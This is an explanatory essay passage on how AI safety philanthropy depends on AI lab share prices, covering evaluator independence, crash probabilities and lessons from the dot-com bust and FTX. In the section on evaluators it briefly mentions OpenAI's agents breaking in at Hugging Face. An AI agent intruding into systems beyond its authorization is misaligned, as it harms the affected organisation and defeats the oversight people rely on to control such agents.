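Slow grantmaking leaves safety funding exposed to a fall in AI valuations for longer. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours (a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient), warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy because so few people can judge the proposals. If the money stays in a lab's shares in the meantime, it could lose most of its value before any researcher receives it.

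### Whether evaluators depend on the labs they judge

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, was one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyze its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. It had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) concludes from this that independent scrutiny "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations." A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else.

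Evaluators whose donors hold AI shares face two risks. They could lose their funding in a crash, when a desperate lab most needs watching. Their donors could also lose money when an evaluator finds something bad. A donor with $10 billion of Anthropic shares would lose $500 million if a damning report cut the price by 5%, which is about fourteen times Redwood's grant. The evaluator could feel pressure even without a threat from the donor, because it knows who pays its salaries.

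The funding records support only part of the charge so far. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford's center on philanthropy, PACS, that over $200 million of Coefficient's giving in 2025 came from other donors. Most of the rest came from her and Moskovitz, whose fortune comes mainly from Facebook. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. The nonprofit would still have more to give if Anthropic's valuation rose.

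Berger responds that the alternatives are worse. He told Smith that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support," that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also denied that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation" and said it has less at stake in the rivalry between the labs than they do. METR has said that it takes no payment from labs for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Goodfire, a venture-funded company and one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, has a more direct connection to a lab because Anthropic took part in its 2025 funding round.

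A donor's bias might also favor one lab over another. A donor with a large stake in Anthropic loses little from a harsh report about OpenAI and might even gain. Critics could test for this by comparing reports on both labs from evaluators with the same funders, though the labs would have to give those evaluators similar access.

Donors could remove most of the problem by selling shares first and then giving evaluators several years of funding at once. An evaluator that spends $30 million a year could operate indefinitely on a $600 million endowment paying out 5% a year. Such an endowment would equal about half a percent of the Anthropic founders' pledges.

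### The odds of a crash

In October 2026, Austin Chen asked people who work on AI safety strategy about a crash and collected comments from about five of them. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) defines a crash as a drop of around 80% in the leading labs' valuations or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude gave it a 10% chance, but said their own guess would have been higher, even though they are optimistic about AI. Another suggested asking AI models for a forecast, saying that they now forecast better than people.

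Ten percent is close to the estimate from a standard model of share prices. The model needs a volatility, and 60% a year is high but not unusual for a company tied to AI. With that volatility and an expected return of zero, a lab's shares have about a 7% chance of being 80% lower in two years, and about a 12% chance of falling that far at some point before then. A crash at every leading lab at once should be less likely than a crash at one, though not by much if the same news moves them all.

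Chen suspects that large funders, including Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, have much of their wealth in AI. One commenter had heard from Anthropic employees that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, but didn't know whether that was true. According to Stan, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei warning that Anthropic's IPO could bring risk into the financial system. If Warren and the employees are right, donors with no AI shares would lose money too.

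Another commenter wondered whether such losses would matter, because safety funding might be much less valuable if AI slowed down. This is reasonable if slower progress causes the crash, since researchers would have more time before dangerous systems arrived and a smaller budget could achieve more, but AI shares can crash for other reasons.

| Cause of the crash | Danger from AI | Donors' money |
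|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Falls | Falls |
| Borrowing becomes too expensive | Falls somewhat, as labs build less | Falls |
| Cheap rival models take the labs' customers | Stays the same or rises | Falls |
| An AI system causes a disaster | Rises | Falls |

The fall in OpenAI and Anthropic futures around the release of Kimi K3 was a mild example of cheap competition. Chen describes another case, in which the government shuts down Anthropic and favors a rival's model. Donors with Anthropic shares would lose almost everything while AI development continued. Mission hedging works only if the donor's shares rise and fall with the danger from AI, and shares in a single lab may not.

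### What happened after 2000 and 2022

The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, after the dot-com boom. Corporate research spending fell much less. US National Science Foundation surveys found that companies cut research and development spending in the United States by about 4% in 2002, then the largest one-year drop on record.

Individual companies varied widely around the average. Intel's shares fell by more than 80%, and its revenue dropped by about a fifth in 2001. But it was profitable and had plenty of cash, and its research spending went from $3.9 billion in 2000 to $4.0 billion in 2002. Lucent, the telephone equipment maker that owned Bell Labs, cut its research spending by more than half between 2001 and 2003. It had lent customers money to buy its equipment, much as Broadcom has offered to finance Anthropic's chip rent, and lost heavily when some went bankrupt.

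On this evidence, a lab's cash should matter more to its research than its share price. After its listing, Anthropic's cash position resembles Intel's, but like Lucent it depends on money moving between suppliers and customers. The comparison is less informative about safety work, because Intel's research led to products it could sell within a few years.

The fall of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is a closer match for the donors. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had paid for the Future Fund, which had committed about $130 million by the middle of that year, only part of it to AI safety. When FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. The bankruptcy estate could also try to recover money that grantees had already received. The nonprofit that started METR's work decided to return a $1.25 million grant.

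Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, couldn't easily fill the gap. Its main source of money was Meta shares, which had lost about three-quarters of their value in fourteen months, and Coefficient paused most new commitments in this area. The effects lasted into the following year. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023), which had made about 250 grants worth roughly $10 million in 2022, told donors in September 2023 that it could be an unusually good time to give.

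Money wasn't the only thing limiting safety research. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had limited its giving too much over a year or two. The team had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. So a crash that halved the money available might cut research by less than half, at least while good projects and the people to judge them are scarce.

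The field recovered within about three years. Meta's shares passed their old peak, and Coefficient gave more in 2025 than ever before. Donors who could wait did much better than those who had to sell. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Its bankruptcy estate sold the shares for about $1.3 billion in 2024, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its value at listing.

The head of an animal welfare charity told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The new money may come from many more donors, but a charity that receives gifts from Anthropic's founders, its staff and its benefit fund still depends on one company's share price.

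The FTX collapse also shows that safety research can lose funding at a bad time. FTX's money came from cryptocurrency, so its failure was not evidence about the danger from AI. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
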